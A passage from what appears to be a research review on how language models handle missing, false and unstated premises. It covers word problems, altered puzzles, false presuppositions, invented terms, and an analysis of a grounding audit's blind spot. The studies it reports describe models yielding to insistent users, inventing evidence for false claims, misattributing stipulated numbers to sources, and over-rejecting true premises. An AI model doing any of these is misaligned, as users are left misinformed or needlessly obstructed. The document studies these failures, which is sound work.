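Madiraju tested four models, which are small by current standards. A response counted as "flagged" if it stated that the question couldn't be answered from the information given, and as "answered" if it gave an answer anyway. Some responses did both. The table covers the premises about people in the problem.

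| Model | Flagged, inert | Flagged, usable | Answered, inert | Answered, usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |

For both kinds of person, the models flagged usable premises 8 to 30 percentage points less often than inert ones, and answered 9 to 37 points more often when the premise was usable. All 16 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The difference in flagging was smaller in the larger model of each family but did not disappear.

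Madiraju argues that computing $42 can be legitimate conditional reasoning, because the question has an answer if we accept that Jones sells each item for $3, and nobody had told the models to rely only on the original problem. Madiraju cites Lewis's rule of accommodation, since going along with a premise that the questioner has stated is normal cooperation. The results show that the presence of usable material affects whether a model checks its premises, but not that the model fails to check them when asked to.

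The charitable reading seems right for most of the usable cases. A price stated in the question isn't a missing premise in the sense that matters for Dana's trip. Surprisingly, the models often flagged these questions anyway. Gemma-4-26B flagged 79% and answered 49%, so it must have done both in more than a quarter of its responses.

The inert cases are better evidence of silent accommodation because the price is actually missing. Models answered between 19% and 47% of them. That may overstate the problem, because Madiraju scored the responses by matching patterns in the text and checked only 40 by hand. In a separate test with direct questions about a missing fact, Gemma-4-E2B committed to an unsupported answer only 3% of the time.

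A separate test compared asking for a fact with asserting it. When a user asks how many settlements the Normans controlled, a model replies that the passage doesn't include the number. When the user asks for the total population "given that" they controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants, the model answers 4,800. On the word problems, asserting the fact lowered the flagging rate by 11 to 38 points in the three models tested. On questions about passages, it lowered the rate by 42 points for Gemma-4-E2B. The two Qwen models flagged nearly everything in both versions, so their results there are little evidence either way.

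Some responses attributed the invented premise to the passage instead of only reasoning conditionally from it. One said the passage gives the number of charters the Normans recorded each year, when the number appeared only in the question. A user may stipulate a number for the sake of argument, but a model is wrong to report it as the content of a source. This mistake would matter more if the premise came from a search result or another AI system, which has no authority to stipulate anything.

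### Wrong steps and deleted steps

An error that contradicts the problem is still an error, even when the reasoning is conditional. Madiraju tested this by deleting one intermediate value from Gemma-4-E2B's reasoning chain or replacing it with a wrong one, and checking whether the model still reached the correct answer.

| Position of the value | Correct after deletion | Correct after corruption |
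|---|---|---|
| Early | 42% | 19% |
| Middle | 78% | 23% |
| Late | 98% | 35% |

The model usually recovered from a late deletion, presumably by recomputing the missing value. When a wrong value replaced it, the model could continue from that value, and it flagged the error only 34% of the time, even though the original problem contained everything needed to check it. This is stronger evidence of a failure to check than the Jones example, although it comes from a single small model.

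Madiraju also had the four models judge whether the answers in finished solutions followed. Some solutions had a required step deleted, some contained an invented supporting fact, and others were intact. The models passed 78% to 99% of the solutions with a deleted step and rejected at most 3.3% of the intact ones.

These pass rates sound worse than they are, because the judges were asked whether the answer followed and may rightly have passed a solution whose missing step a reader could easily infer. Qwen2.5-3B returned only the word "VALID" for 148 of 150 items, which suggests that it was barely judging them. Gemma-4-26B did discriminate, rejecting 29% of the solutions with an invented fact and 5% of those with a deleted step. Madiraju had predicted the opposite, that judges would be more lenient towards invented facts.

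Madiraju tried to remedy this by telling Gemma-4-E2B to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding, but the model did worse. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and it correctly rejected only 5% of contradictory questions, down from 30%. This result comes from one prompt on one model, and the instructions Gu and colleagues used worked much better.

### Filling the gap from memory

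In the experiments so far, the model had to invent the missing premise or take it from the question. With a famous puzzle, it can also recall a premise from the original version. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) changed the conditions of 25 well-known puzzles to create 149 variants with different answers. Leading models solved the originals almost perfectly, but on the variants o3 got 60% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%, Claude Sonnet 4 54% and GPT-4o 30%.

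In one puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each chooses a direction at random. There are eight combinations, and the ants avoid a collision only in the two where they all go the same way, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In a variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide and the probability is 0. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4 to the variant.

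These models had restored the free choice of direction that the variant removed. One response explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", which is not unreasonable because the phrase is odd and looks like a typing error. A clearer case is the riddle about a prisoner who can choose a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years and must therefore be dead. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changed three years to three days, but one response still chose the lions, on the grounds that they would be dead or too weak to be dangerous.

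Getting a variant wrong doesn't prove that the model remembered the original. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested for memory more directly by pairing 30 riddles with versions that had no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which can be explained just by counting the days.

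Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions. People averaged 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the altered versions. Fascendini and colleagues measured memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of each riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is the best evidence that memorisation causes some of these errors, although all nine models ran without extended reasoning.

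Reasoning may help with this. In the puzzle study, o3 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4o, and the reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude beat their non-reasoning counterparts by 10 and 8 points. But these pairs differ in more than reasoning. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) also describes reasoning models that override conditions the user has changed and fall back on a familiar version of the problem.

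A task's wording can also lead a model to fall back on a familiar premise. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each gets one year in prison if both cooperate and three if both defect. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other gets five years. Ong then swapped the two labels throughout the rules, so that each player got one year if both chose "defect".

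GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo played the first round 20 times under each set of rules. When the prompt named the game, neither model defected, whether or not Ong had swapped the labels. When the prompt left out the name but kept the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect", GPT-4o defected in 35% of the swapped games and Mistral-Nemo in 15%. With neutral players, choices called X and Y, and dollars instead of years, the rates for the equivalent move rose to 100% and 75%. These figures are for prompts that asked the models to reason first.

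In the swapped game, "cooperating" gives a player a shorter sentence in that round whatever the other player does, just as defecting does in the standard game, so choosing it isn't a mistake in itself. But the models said they would start by cooperating to encourage mutual cooperation, which under the swapped rules means three years each. That reasoning depends on the usual payoffs, which the prompt had replaced.

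The sample is small, the models are old, and Ong didn't test any reasoning models. But unlike deleting a premise, Ong's design keeps all the information in the prompt, and changing only the wording changes whether the model uses it. In one chain from the version without the game's name, GPT-4o restated some of the new payoffs correctly but wrote that a lone defector goes free, as in the standard game. A reader could catch that error by comparing the chain with the rules, but the chains that only recommended starting with cooperation never stated the old payoffs.

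## Do reasoning models challenge false presuppositions in a question?

The question "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" contains the false assumption that a linguist invented the lightbulb. It isn't missing any information, unlike a word problem with a missing price. The words "which linguist" convey the assumption, so a model doesn't have to reconstruct it as it would the length of Dana's trip. The assumption also conflicts with known facts, so it isn't a harmless stipulation like the price in the question about Jones. A model that answers only "Thomas Edison" has silently accommodated a premise that it could have rejected.

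In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) argued that question-answering systems should check what a question takes for granted. In one of their examples, Bing gave 1896 as the year Marie Curie discovered uranium, which she didn't discover. They also examined 100 real questions that annotators couldn't answer from a given Wikipedia page. In 30 of them, the problem was a presupposition that the page didn't support. Question words such as "which" triggered 19 of these presuppositions, and "the" triggered ten. The last was triggered by a factive verb, a verb such as "discover" or "regret" that presupposes that what follows it is true.

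Kim and colleagues proposed a system that writes out a question's presuppositions, checks each against the page, and tells the user which one it couldn't verify. People who compared answers preferred this kind of explanation to a bare "unanswerable". The first step worked fairly well, with 134 of 162 presuppositions correct. In one error, the rules turned "Bachelor's degree" into the presupposition that somebody called Bachelor has a degree. The second step hardly worked: the best checker was right 79% of the time, compared with 78% for always giving the more common verdict.

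### What happens when the user insists

In the main study of reasoning models, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, started from about 13,000 claims, some true and some false. Roughly 10,400 were general-knowledge claims based on Wikipedia, 1,945 concerned health and 693 concerned science. They turned each claim into five queries that expressed increasing confidence in it. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx is east of the Nile, the levels work like this:

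- Level 0 asks whether the claim is true.
- Level 1 mentions having heard it and asks for more information.
- Level 2 calls it widely accepted and asks for further evidence.
- Level 3 cites credible sources and asks for help with an article confirming it.
- Level 4 tells the model to compile a report confirming it.

The study compared reasoning modes with modes that used little or no reasoning in GPT-OSS 20B, two sizes of Qwen 3, GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. A judge model classified each response as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or doing neither, and its labels closely matched those of human annotators on a sample. The table shows how often models disagreed with false claims.

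| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, no reasoning | 73% | 59% | 48% | 30% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 79% | 69% | 63% | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 79% | 68% | 63% | 51% | 54% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium reasoning | 79% | 71% | 67% | 61% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no reasoning | 83% | 78% | 75% | 62% | 45% |
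| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 84% | 79% | 76% | 70% | 59% |

Sathyanathan and colleagues report that reasoning raised accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points across all claims, including true ones. On false claims alone, the gain ranged from under 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 13 for GPT-OSS. The reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false presuppositions. That range includes level 0, where the user hasn't assumed anything. Without that level, the models left 29% to 47% unchallenged.

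Insistence made models more likely to agree with true claims as well as false ones. Between insistence levels 0 and 4, GPT-OSS with medium reasoning went from 64% to 81% correct on true claims, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning went from 80% to 91%.

Scores on false claims fall most steeply when the task changes from answering a question to writing an article. Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning lost 8 points between levels 0 and 2, then nearly 18 between levels 2 and 4. A model that writes a one-sided report on request may be following instructions without having accepted the claim. This could still be harmful if the report concerns a health claim, but it is a different failure from missing a false assumption.

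"Presupposition" is also used more loosely here than in linguistics. "It isn't widely accepted that the Sphinx is east of the Nile" doesn't imply that the Sphinx is there, so "widely accepted" fails the negation test. The five levels mostly measure how strongly the user vouches for a claim. To find out whether particular triggers matter, we have to look at older models.

### Politicians at the wrong conference

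Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, wrote 1,104 yes-or-no questions in German, each falsely presupposing that a politician had done something at another party's conference. One question was whether the far-right AfD resented the fact that Tino Chrupalla, one of its leaders, held a language course at the conference of the centre-right CDU. The activity was either likely, such as a speech, or unlikely, such as karaoke. The researchers used 23 presupposition triggers of seven types and put each in a plain question, a negated question and one with a word like "possibly". Presuppositions normally project from all three forms, so a well-informed listener should object to every question.

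Human annotators judged that GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 84% of its responses, Llama 3 8B in 16% and Mistral 7B in 2%. The table gives results for four of the trigger types and for the other conditions. Responses that neither rejected nor accepted the presupposition make up the rest.

| Condition | GPT-4o rejected | GPT-4o accepted | Llama rejected | Llama accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
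| Factive verbs ("regret") | 82% | 14% | 19% | 50% |
| Change-of-state verbs ("stop") | 90% | 6% | 18% | 44% |
| Possessives | 74% | 6% | 22% | 44% |
| Particles (probably words like "again") | 80% | 9% | 3% | 67% |
| Plain question | 85% | 10% | 21% | 53% |
| Negated question | 85% | 9% | 16% | 51% |
| Question with "possibly" | 83% | 11% | 9% | 46% |
| Likely activity | 74% | 18% | 11% | 58% |
| Unlikely activity | 94% | 2% | 20% | 43% |

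The embedding made no significant difference to GPT-4o. Llama rejected fewer presuppositions under "possibly", but it also accepted fewer, because more of its answers were vague. Plausibility affected both models. GPT-4o accepted 18% of the false presuppositions about likely activities and only 2% of those about unlikely ones. Similarly, people accept more readily that a club has a bouncer than that a circus does.

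Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) also tested, in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, whether a model objects to a false presupposition when it has the relevant knowledge. They took German parties' positions from an official voting-advice website. They asked about each position directly ("Is it true that the AfD is in favour of permanent border controls?") and then in a loaded question that presupposed the opposite ("Did voters resent the fact that the AfD is not in favour ...?"). GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly but rejected the false presupposition in only 38.1% of its responses to the loaded ones.

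Patchy knowledge explains only part of that gap. Even for positions where GPT-4o answered the direct questions correctly all six times, it rejected the false presupposition in all three attempts for only 53% of the loaded questions. Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models imitate people's reluctance to contradict each other. GPT-4o was right more often when the correct answer to a direct question was yes (89.5%) than when it was no (63.6%). This fits that idea, but a simple bias towards "yes" would produce the same pattern. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026), in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, also offer an explanation based on how people use language in conversation.

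Both studies tested GPT-4o on presuppositions triggered by factive verbs, and it rejected 82% of those about conferences but 38% of those about party positions. Since the type of trigger was the same, the content probably accounts for most of the difference. A party's policy on border controls is easy to get wrong, whereas the claim that a politician sang karaoke at a rival's conference sounds absurd.

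### Things that don't exist

Presuppositions of existence were the most common kind Kim and colleagues found. To test them on a large scale, Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, invented more than 62,000 terms and names, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or happened. The table shows how often models gave a substantive answer about invented terms instead of declining. For the question about existence, it counts answers that didn't deny or doubt that the term exists.

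| Model | Does it exist? | When? | Where? | What does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 31% | 44% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 22% | 31% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 14% | 27% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 1% | 4% | 26% |

With low reasoning, GPT-OSS almost never confirmed that invented terms exist, but it gave a place of origin for nearly three-quarters of them. It did this less often with more reasoning. The GPT-OSS figures exclude responses that didn't reach a final answer, including some longer reasoning chains that ran out of space. Llama did much better on dates and places, partly because it also declines to answer many questions about real things.

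The questions about meaning are weaker evidence. "What does 'levamisole dermatitis' mean?" presupposes at most that the phrase means something, so a model can explain the words without accepting that the condition exists. Jung and Gonen partly allow for this by counting a response as declining if it breaks the term into parts and guesses at the meaning. "When did it originate?" is a better test because answering with a date presupposes that the condition exists.

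Models often accept a presupposition that they would deny if asked about it directly. This extends beyond presuppositions of existence, since GPT-4o did the same with factive verbs and party positions. Sieker and colleagues' study allows a closer comparison because it includes possessives such as "his speech", which presupposes that there was a speech. GPT-4o rejected presuppositions carried by possessives less often than those carried by factive verbs or particles, while Llama rejected those carried by possessives most often. But trigger type had no significant effect of its own on rejection in either model once the other conditions were accounted for. There is no good evidence that models generally treat a presupposition of existence differently from one carried by "regret". Presuppositions carried by "again" are harder to judge, partly because Kim and colleagues excluded such adverbs for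 being rare in their data.

### The cost of checking every question

An obvious remedy is to have the model check every question's presuppositions before answering. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested how this affects answers to ordinary questions. They used four collections (search queries, questions from Reddit, questions about cancer and a synthetic set) that contain both ordinary questions and ones with false presuppositions. They compared plain answering with methods that look for false assumptions, including several that list a question's presuppositions and check each one. The models were Gemini 3 Flash and several open models with around 8 billion parameters.

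A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5. A 5 meant clearly and accurately correcting a question's false presupposition, or answering an ordinary question without disputing it. In almost every setting, methods that did better on questions with false presuppositions did worse on ordinary questions.

How much this matters depends on how often people ask each kind. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from real conversations with ChatGPT and found false presuppositions in about 13%. They then combined the scores accordingly:

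expected score = 0.13 × (score on false-presupposition questions) + 0.87 × (score on ordinary questions)

A method therefore has to gain almost seven points on the first kind to offset a one-point loss on the second. Plain answering was the best method by this measure.

The sample had only 100 questions, so the true share could plausibly be between 8% and 21%. Wang and colleagues contrast their figure with the 21% that Kim and colleagues reported, but Kim's 21% was a share of only the unanswerable questions. These made up about half of Kim's dataset, so the share of all questions was about 11%, close to Wang's estimate.

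The formula also treats a needless objection and an uncorrected falsehood as equally bad. A patient might put up with several needless objections to avoid one dangerous misunderstanding. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that false presuppositions may be more common in medicine.

To find the cause of the trade-off, they gave models presuppositions that were already written out and asked whether each was true or false. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash.

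| Sources and mode | Cancer: false ones rejected | Cancer: true ones accepted | Synthetic: false ones rejected | Synthetic: true ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sources | 93% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
| No sources, reasoning | 98% | 22% | 92% | 72% |
| All documents | 98% | 25% | 95% | 66% |
| All documents, reasoning | 96% | 13% | 97% | 51% |
| Web search | 96% | 31% | 94% | 76% |
| Web search, reasoning | 98% | 21% | 94% | 76% |

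The model caught nearly all the false presuppositions but also rejected many true ones, and reasoning usually made this over-rejection worse. The same shift toward rejection may explain part of reasoning's benefit in Sathyanathan and colleagues' study. With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B became more likely to disagree in general. It disagreed with 67% of false claims, up from 55%, but agreed with only 70% of true ones, down from 77%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both.

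Even the best checker in the table would be a nuisance in practice. Suppose it checks 100 questions with one presupposition each, 13 of them false. At the web-search rates for the synthetic set, it would correctly flag 12 of the false presuppositions and wrongly flag about 21 of the other 87, so most of its flags would be mistaken. Questions with several presuppositions would be wrongly flagged more often, because the checker could make a mistake on each one.

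The checking prompt may contribute to the problem because it allows only a one-word answer, "true" or "false", which leaves no option for a presupposition the model can't confirm. Kim and colleagues' system responded only that it "could not verify" the assumption, which is a milder mistake than "false" when the assumption is true.

Models that check premises poorly can also object to sound ones. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five small open models on real questions from Reddit. When asked whether a question's premises were sound, the models mostly answered yes. Qwen2.5-7B gave an average score of 0.93 to sound questions and 0.84 to those with false presuppositions. An instruction to check premises before answering led to more objections, but to sound and false premises alike, so the objections were not much more accurate. The false-challenge rate was 57%.

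Asking the models directly to separate the two kinds of question scored 0.67 at best, where 0.5 is chance. Classifiers that used the models' internal activations did somewhat better, scoring 0.69 to 0.73. When Wagner used a classifier to decide which questions needed the instruction, the share of objections that were correct tripled.

### Doubts in the reasoning chain

Nearly all of these results come from final answers, so they rarely show whether a model noticed the false assumption while reasoning. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 reasoning chains from GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B, all of which led to answers supporting a false claim. The models expressed uncertainty in 57% of the chains, and more often when the user was more insistent. In 82% of these, the model made small factual errors while gathering support for the claim, then built on them. In 43% of the failures, models presented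 evidence selectively or misrepresented it. In about 12%, they invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article or report.

Some of those chains contained a doubt that the answer left out. But doubting a claim isn't the same as recognising that it's false, and the researchers read only the chains from failed answers, so we can't tell how often similar doubts led to a correction. Unlike two of the missing-premise studies, none of these studies separates cases where the model failed to notice a false presupposition from cases where it noticed but didn't challenge it.

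The neutral queries provide some indirect evidence. GPT-OSS with medium reasoning disagreed with 79% of the false claims when asked neutrally, but with only 30% when told to write a report. So for roughly half the claims, it could produce the correction but didn't when writing the report. The scores don't show whether the correction appeared in its chain of thought in those cases.

Final answers can also hide a presupposition failure by changing the subject. Jung and Gonen describe how a model asked about the invented "deathinducing excitation" might explain the real "death-inducing signaling complex" without mentioning the switch. Even if every sentence in such an answer were true, the user would still believe that the invented thing exists.

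In all these experiments, the false presupposition is in the user's question. Dana's return ticket first appeared in the model's reasoning, so a system that checked only the question's presuppositions would never examine it.

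## Why do tests that alter stated premises miss the unstated ones?

To find something like Dana's ticket, we have to examine the reasoning chain. One way is to change a premise in the problem, run the model again and see which steps change. A step that stays the same may not have depended on that premise. Nakamura (2026), in *Interventional Grounding Audits*, made this a systematic test and reported that 66% of GPT-4o's correct solutions contained a step that didn't respond to a premise it needed. But that figure comes from a limitation of the test, and a perfect reasoner would do no better. The test also can't examine unstated premises, because it works by changing stated ones.

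### How the audit works

Nakamura used ProntoQA, a set of logic problems generated by a program. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built it so that they could check every step of a reasoning chain and not just the final answer. The program makes up a short chain of categories, such as "every cat is a carnivore" and "every carnivore is a mammal". It then puts an individual in one of the categories ("Fae is a cat") and works up the chain to a conclusion. The categories can also be invented words, such as "wumpus". Every step uses the same rule:

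From ∀x(f(x) → g(x)) and f(a), infer g(a).

The program generates both the problem and its proof, so researchers know which premises each step needs. Each problem has one premise that introduces an entity, such as "Fae is a cat", and only the first proof step uses it directly.

The audit takes each step in a model's chain and each premise in the problem, and asks whether the step depends directly on the premise. It makes three kinds of change, all to the input and not to the chain the model has written:

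- Consistent substitution replaces a predicate from the premise with an invented word, such as "zqwumpus", in every premise where it occurs.
- Local substitution replaces the predicate in that premise only.
- Rephrasing changes the wording but keeps the meaning, as in "all wumpuses are tumpuses" and "every wumpus is a tumpus".

The test replaces the predicate that the premise applies to its subject. This predicate is "tumpus" in "every wumpus is a tumpus" and "wumpus" in "Alex is a wumpus".

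After each run, a program reduces every step to a normalised conclusion. "Since wumpuses are tumpuses and Alex is a wumpus, Alex is a tumpus" becomes is(alex, tumpus). The program then compares the conclusions across runs and gives one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | Conclusion after substitution | Conclusion after rephrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Changes | Stays the same |
| Insensitive | Stays the same | Stays the same |
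| Input-sensitive | Changes | Changes |
| Unstable | Stays the same | Changes |
| Unparseable | The program can't read at least one of the conclusions | |

Rephrasing is a control. If a step changes when only the wording changes, a change after substitution is weak evidence that the step depends on the premise.

### What it found

Nakamura ran the audit on 50 problems, each with four to seven premises and a proof of three to five steps. He measured the audit's accuracy with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported dependencies that are real) and recall (the share of real dependencies that the audit reports).

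F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With consistent substitution, the audit found 150 real dependencies in GPT-4o's chains, missed 33 and reported 39 that weren't real. Its precision was 150/189, its recall 150/183 and its F1 0.806.

| Model and method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, self-consistency | 0.226 | 0.715 | 0.343 |
| GPT-4o, simple text comparison | 0.801 | 0.774 | 0.787 |
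| GPT-4o, consistent substitution | 0.794 | 0.820 | 0.806 |
| GPT-4o, consistent and local substitution, filtered | 0.756 | 0.895 | 0.819 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, consistent substitution | 1.000 | 0.774 | 0.872 |

Self-consistency is an easy method to beat, though Nakamura emphasises the audit's lead over it (0.806 to 0.343). Self-consistency runs the model five times on the same problem, looks for steps that recur, and counts every premise as a dependency of each recurring step, because it can't tell which premises a step uses. The simple text comparison is a fairer baseline. It scored 0.787 on GPT-4o, well inside the audit's 95% confidence interval of 0.760 to 0.852, and 0.874 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, slightly more than the audit.

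With GPT-4o, the audit missed all 33 dependencies that involved an entity-introduction premise and found all 150 of the other dependencies it could score. With Claude, 49 of the 50 misses involved entity-introduction premises, and the remaining one involved a negative premise, "Flolpuses are not flulpuses".

### Why renaming can't reveal the premise about Alex

That split follows from how consistent substitution works. Suppose a problem's premises are that every wumpus is a tumpus and that Alex is a wumpus. The table shows what a perfect reasoner could conclude after each substitution.

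| Version | Premises | What follows about Alex |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Every wumpus is a tumpus. Alex is a wumpus. | Alex is a tumpus |
| "Tumpus" replaced everywhere | Every wumpus is a zqtumpus. Alex is a wumpus. | Alex is a zqtumpus |
| "Wumpus" replaced everywhere | Every zqwumpus is a tumpus. Alex is a zqwumpus. | Alex is a tumpus |
| "Wumpus" replaced in the second premise only | Every wumpus is a tumpus. Alex is a zqwumpus. | Nothing about tumpuses |

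The audit replaces "wumpus" everywhere to test whether the step depends on "Alex is a wumpus". The two premises still share a term, so they still imply that Alex is a tumpus.

We can prove that this always happens. Under the standard definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* (2005), an argument is valid if no interpretation of its non-logical words makes the premises true and the conclusion untrue. A new word can have any interpretation that the old word could, so replacing one with the other throughout an argument doesn't affect its validity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Truth* (2006) uses the form of the wumpus argument as one of its main examples. If a is a P and every P is a Q, then a is a Q, whatever we substitute for the letters.

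Let Γ be the premises and φ the conclusion of a step. Let Γ′ and φ′ be the same premises and conclusion with one predicate replaced throughout by a word that didn't appear before.

1. φ follows from Γ if and only if φ′ follows from Γ′, since renaming preserves validity.
2. If φ doesn't contain the replaced predicate, φ′ is the same sentence as φ, so φ follows from Γ if and only if φ follows from Γ′.

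The conclusion "Alex is a tumpus" doesn't contain "wumpus", so a perfect reasoner will reach it both before and after the substitution. Under the audit, that step counts as insensitive to the premise that Alex is a wumpus. A model that stopped drawing the conclusion would be wrong but would get a better result.

The perfect recall on other premises has a similar explanation. Replacing "tumpus" everywhere forces any correct reasoner to write the new word in the conclusion. If a model reasons correctly, we can therefore predict these verdicts without running it again by checking whether the replaced word appears in the step's conclusion.

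### "Right answer, wrong reasoning"

Nakamura classifies a problem as "right answer, wrong reasoning" if the final answer is correct but at least one step is insensitive to a premise it directly needs. GPT-4o solved all 50 problems, and 33 of them (66%) met this definition. All 33 involved an entity-introduction premise. Nakamura acknowledges that consistent substitution has a blind spot for these premises, but still presents the result as a warning sign that other methods miss. The result doesn't show that GPT-4o ignored the premises, because the test would have given the same result if GPT-4o had used them correctly.

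The 66% seems to measure how often the audit could parse the relevant step. Each problem has one entity-introduction premise, and the audit scored it in 33 problems and missed it in all 33. Claude Sonnet 4.5's more regular style is easier to parse, and its rate of "wrong reasoning" was 49 out of 50. The published figures imply that the audit detected the premise in the 50th problem, presumably because Claude's output changed for an unrelated reason.

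The rate also rose when Nakamura fixed errors in the audit. The workshop version of *Interventional Grounding Audits* reported a rate of 28%, or 14 problems, two of which didn't involve entity-introduction premises. Nakamura then found that some substitutions had accidentally used different invented words for the same category, and the program had matched steps to the proof by number instead of by content. After the corrections, those two cases disappeared and the total more than doubled.

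Nakamura also lists 30 cases of "misrepresentation", in which a step mentions a premise but doesn't respond to changes in it. In one case, GPT-4o writes that since bonkuses are bunkuses and Stella is a bonkus, Stella is a bunkus. Replacing "bonkus" everywhere leaves the conclusion unchanged, as expected from the proof. But local substitution showed that this step depended on the premise about Stella, so GPT-4o had described its reasoning accurately.

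Normalising the conclusions removes some useful evidence. After one substitution, Claude wrote "Since zqfumpuses are falpuses (premise 1), Yuki is a falpus". The first clause shows that Claude was following the altered premises, but the audit compares only the second.

### What local substitution recovers

Local substitution avoids the problem by changing a term in one premise, which breaks the inference. If Alex is a zqwumpus and every wumpus is a tumpus, the premises no longer imply that Alex is a tumpus. A model that relied on the original premise that Alex is a wumpus should stop drawing that conclusion.

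Adding local substitution raised recall on GPT-4o from 0.820 to 0.905, but precision fell to 0.604 because breaking one link also changes every later step. Nakamura added a filter that ignores a change if the step before it also changed. This raised precision to 0.756 and lowered recall only slightly. The filter works because each ProntoQA proof is a single line of steps, and it would need adapting for proofs that branch.

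The larger difficulty is parsing. The program could parse 92.9% of the outputs after consistent substitution but only 69.2% after local substitution. In a problem about Rex, for example, the program could not parse GPT-4o's output after local substitution, so the audit missed that the first step depended on "Rex is a bunpus".

A likely reason is that the correct response to a broken chain is to say that nothing follows, which can't be written in a form such as is(alex, tumpus). Errors in the workshop version give this some support. When premises accidentally used different names for one category, Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out the break instead of completing the chain. If this explanation is right, local substitution is hardest to score when a model reasons well.

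One solution would be to count "this doesn't follow" as a readable answer. Another would be to move Alex to a different category already in the problem. If the premises also include "every yumpus is a lumpus", changing "Alex is a wumpus" to "Alex is a yumpus" gives a new conclusion that the program can read.

The opposite result would be more interesting here. If a model is told only that Alex is a zqwumpus and still concludes that Alex is a tumpus, it may have assumed that zqwumpuses are wumpuses. Nobody stated that premise, so using it without comment would be silent accommodation. The model could also be sensibly reading "zqwumpus" as a typo, which would be less likely with an invented word that didn't contain "wumpus".

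### Premises with no row

We can think of the audit's results as a table with a row for each stated premise and a column for each step. An unstated premise has no row, so the audit can't assess it, even if the parser is fixed.

If we adapted the audit to Dana's trip, it would have two rows, one for the museum's closing time and one for the time she left. Changing either to make her late should change the model's conclusion, and the audit would then correctly show that the conclusion depends on both premises. But it would leave out the length of the trip, which the conclusion also depends on.

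The recall figures have the same limit, because recall counts only the dependencies listed in the proof. In ProntoQA, the stated premises are enough for the conclusion under classical logic. Positive free logic would also require E!t, the premise that Alex exists, but that premise appears in neither the problem nor the proof. An audit could therefore have perfect recall and still miss it.

Nakamura's study therefore doesn't itself demonstrate silent accommodation. The problems stated that Alex was a wumpus, or the equivalent, so the models were entitled to use that premise. The study shows that a test can miss a premise even when it's written in the input. The test's design already implies that it will miss unstated premises too, so no experiment was needed to establish this.

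### Stating, omitting and denying the premise

To test for an unstated premise, an experimenter has to guess what it is and include a test case for it. Missing-premise benchmarks partly do this by deleting a fact, but a model that still answers could be relying on an assumption, a memory or a bad inference. Madiraju lists directly contradicted premises among the most important controls still to add.

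The following proposed test combines the two ideas, though nobody seems to have run it in full. The experimenter writes three versions of a problem, one that states the premise, one that leaves it out and one that denies it. In Dana's problem, the first version says the trip takes twenty minutes, the second doesn't mention its length and the third says it takes ninety minutes. The table shows how to interpret the answers.

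| Premise stated | Premise omitted | Premise denied | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In time | In time | Not in time | The model supplied the premise |
| In time | In time | In time | The answer didn't depend on the premise, and may be a guess, a memory or a mistake |
| In time | Can't tell, or "in time if the trip was short" | Not in time | The model noticed the gap |
| In time | Not in time | Not in time | The model supplied a different premise, or treated the missing one as false |
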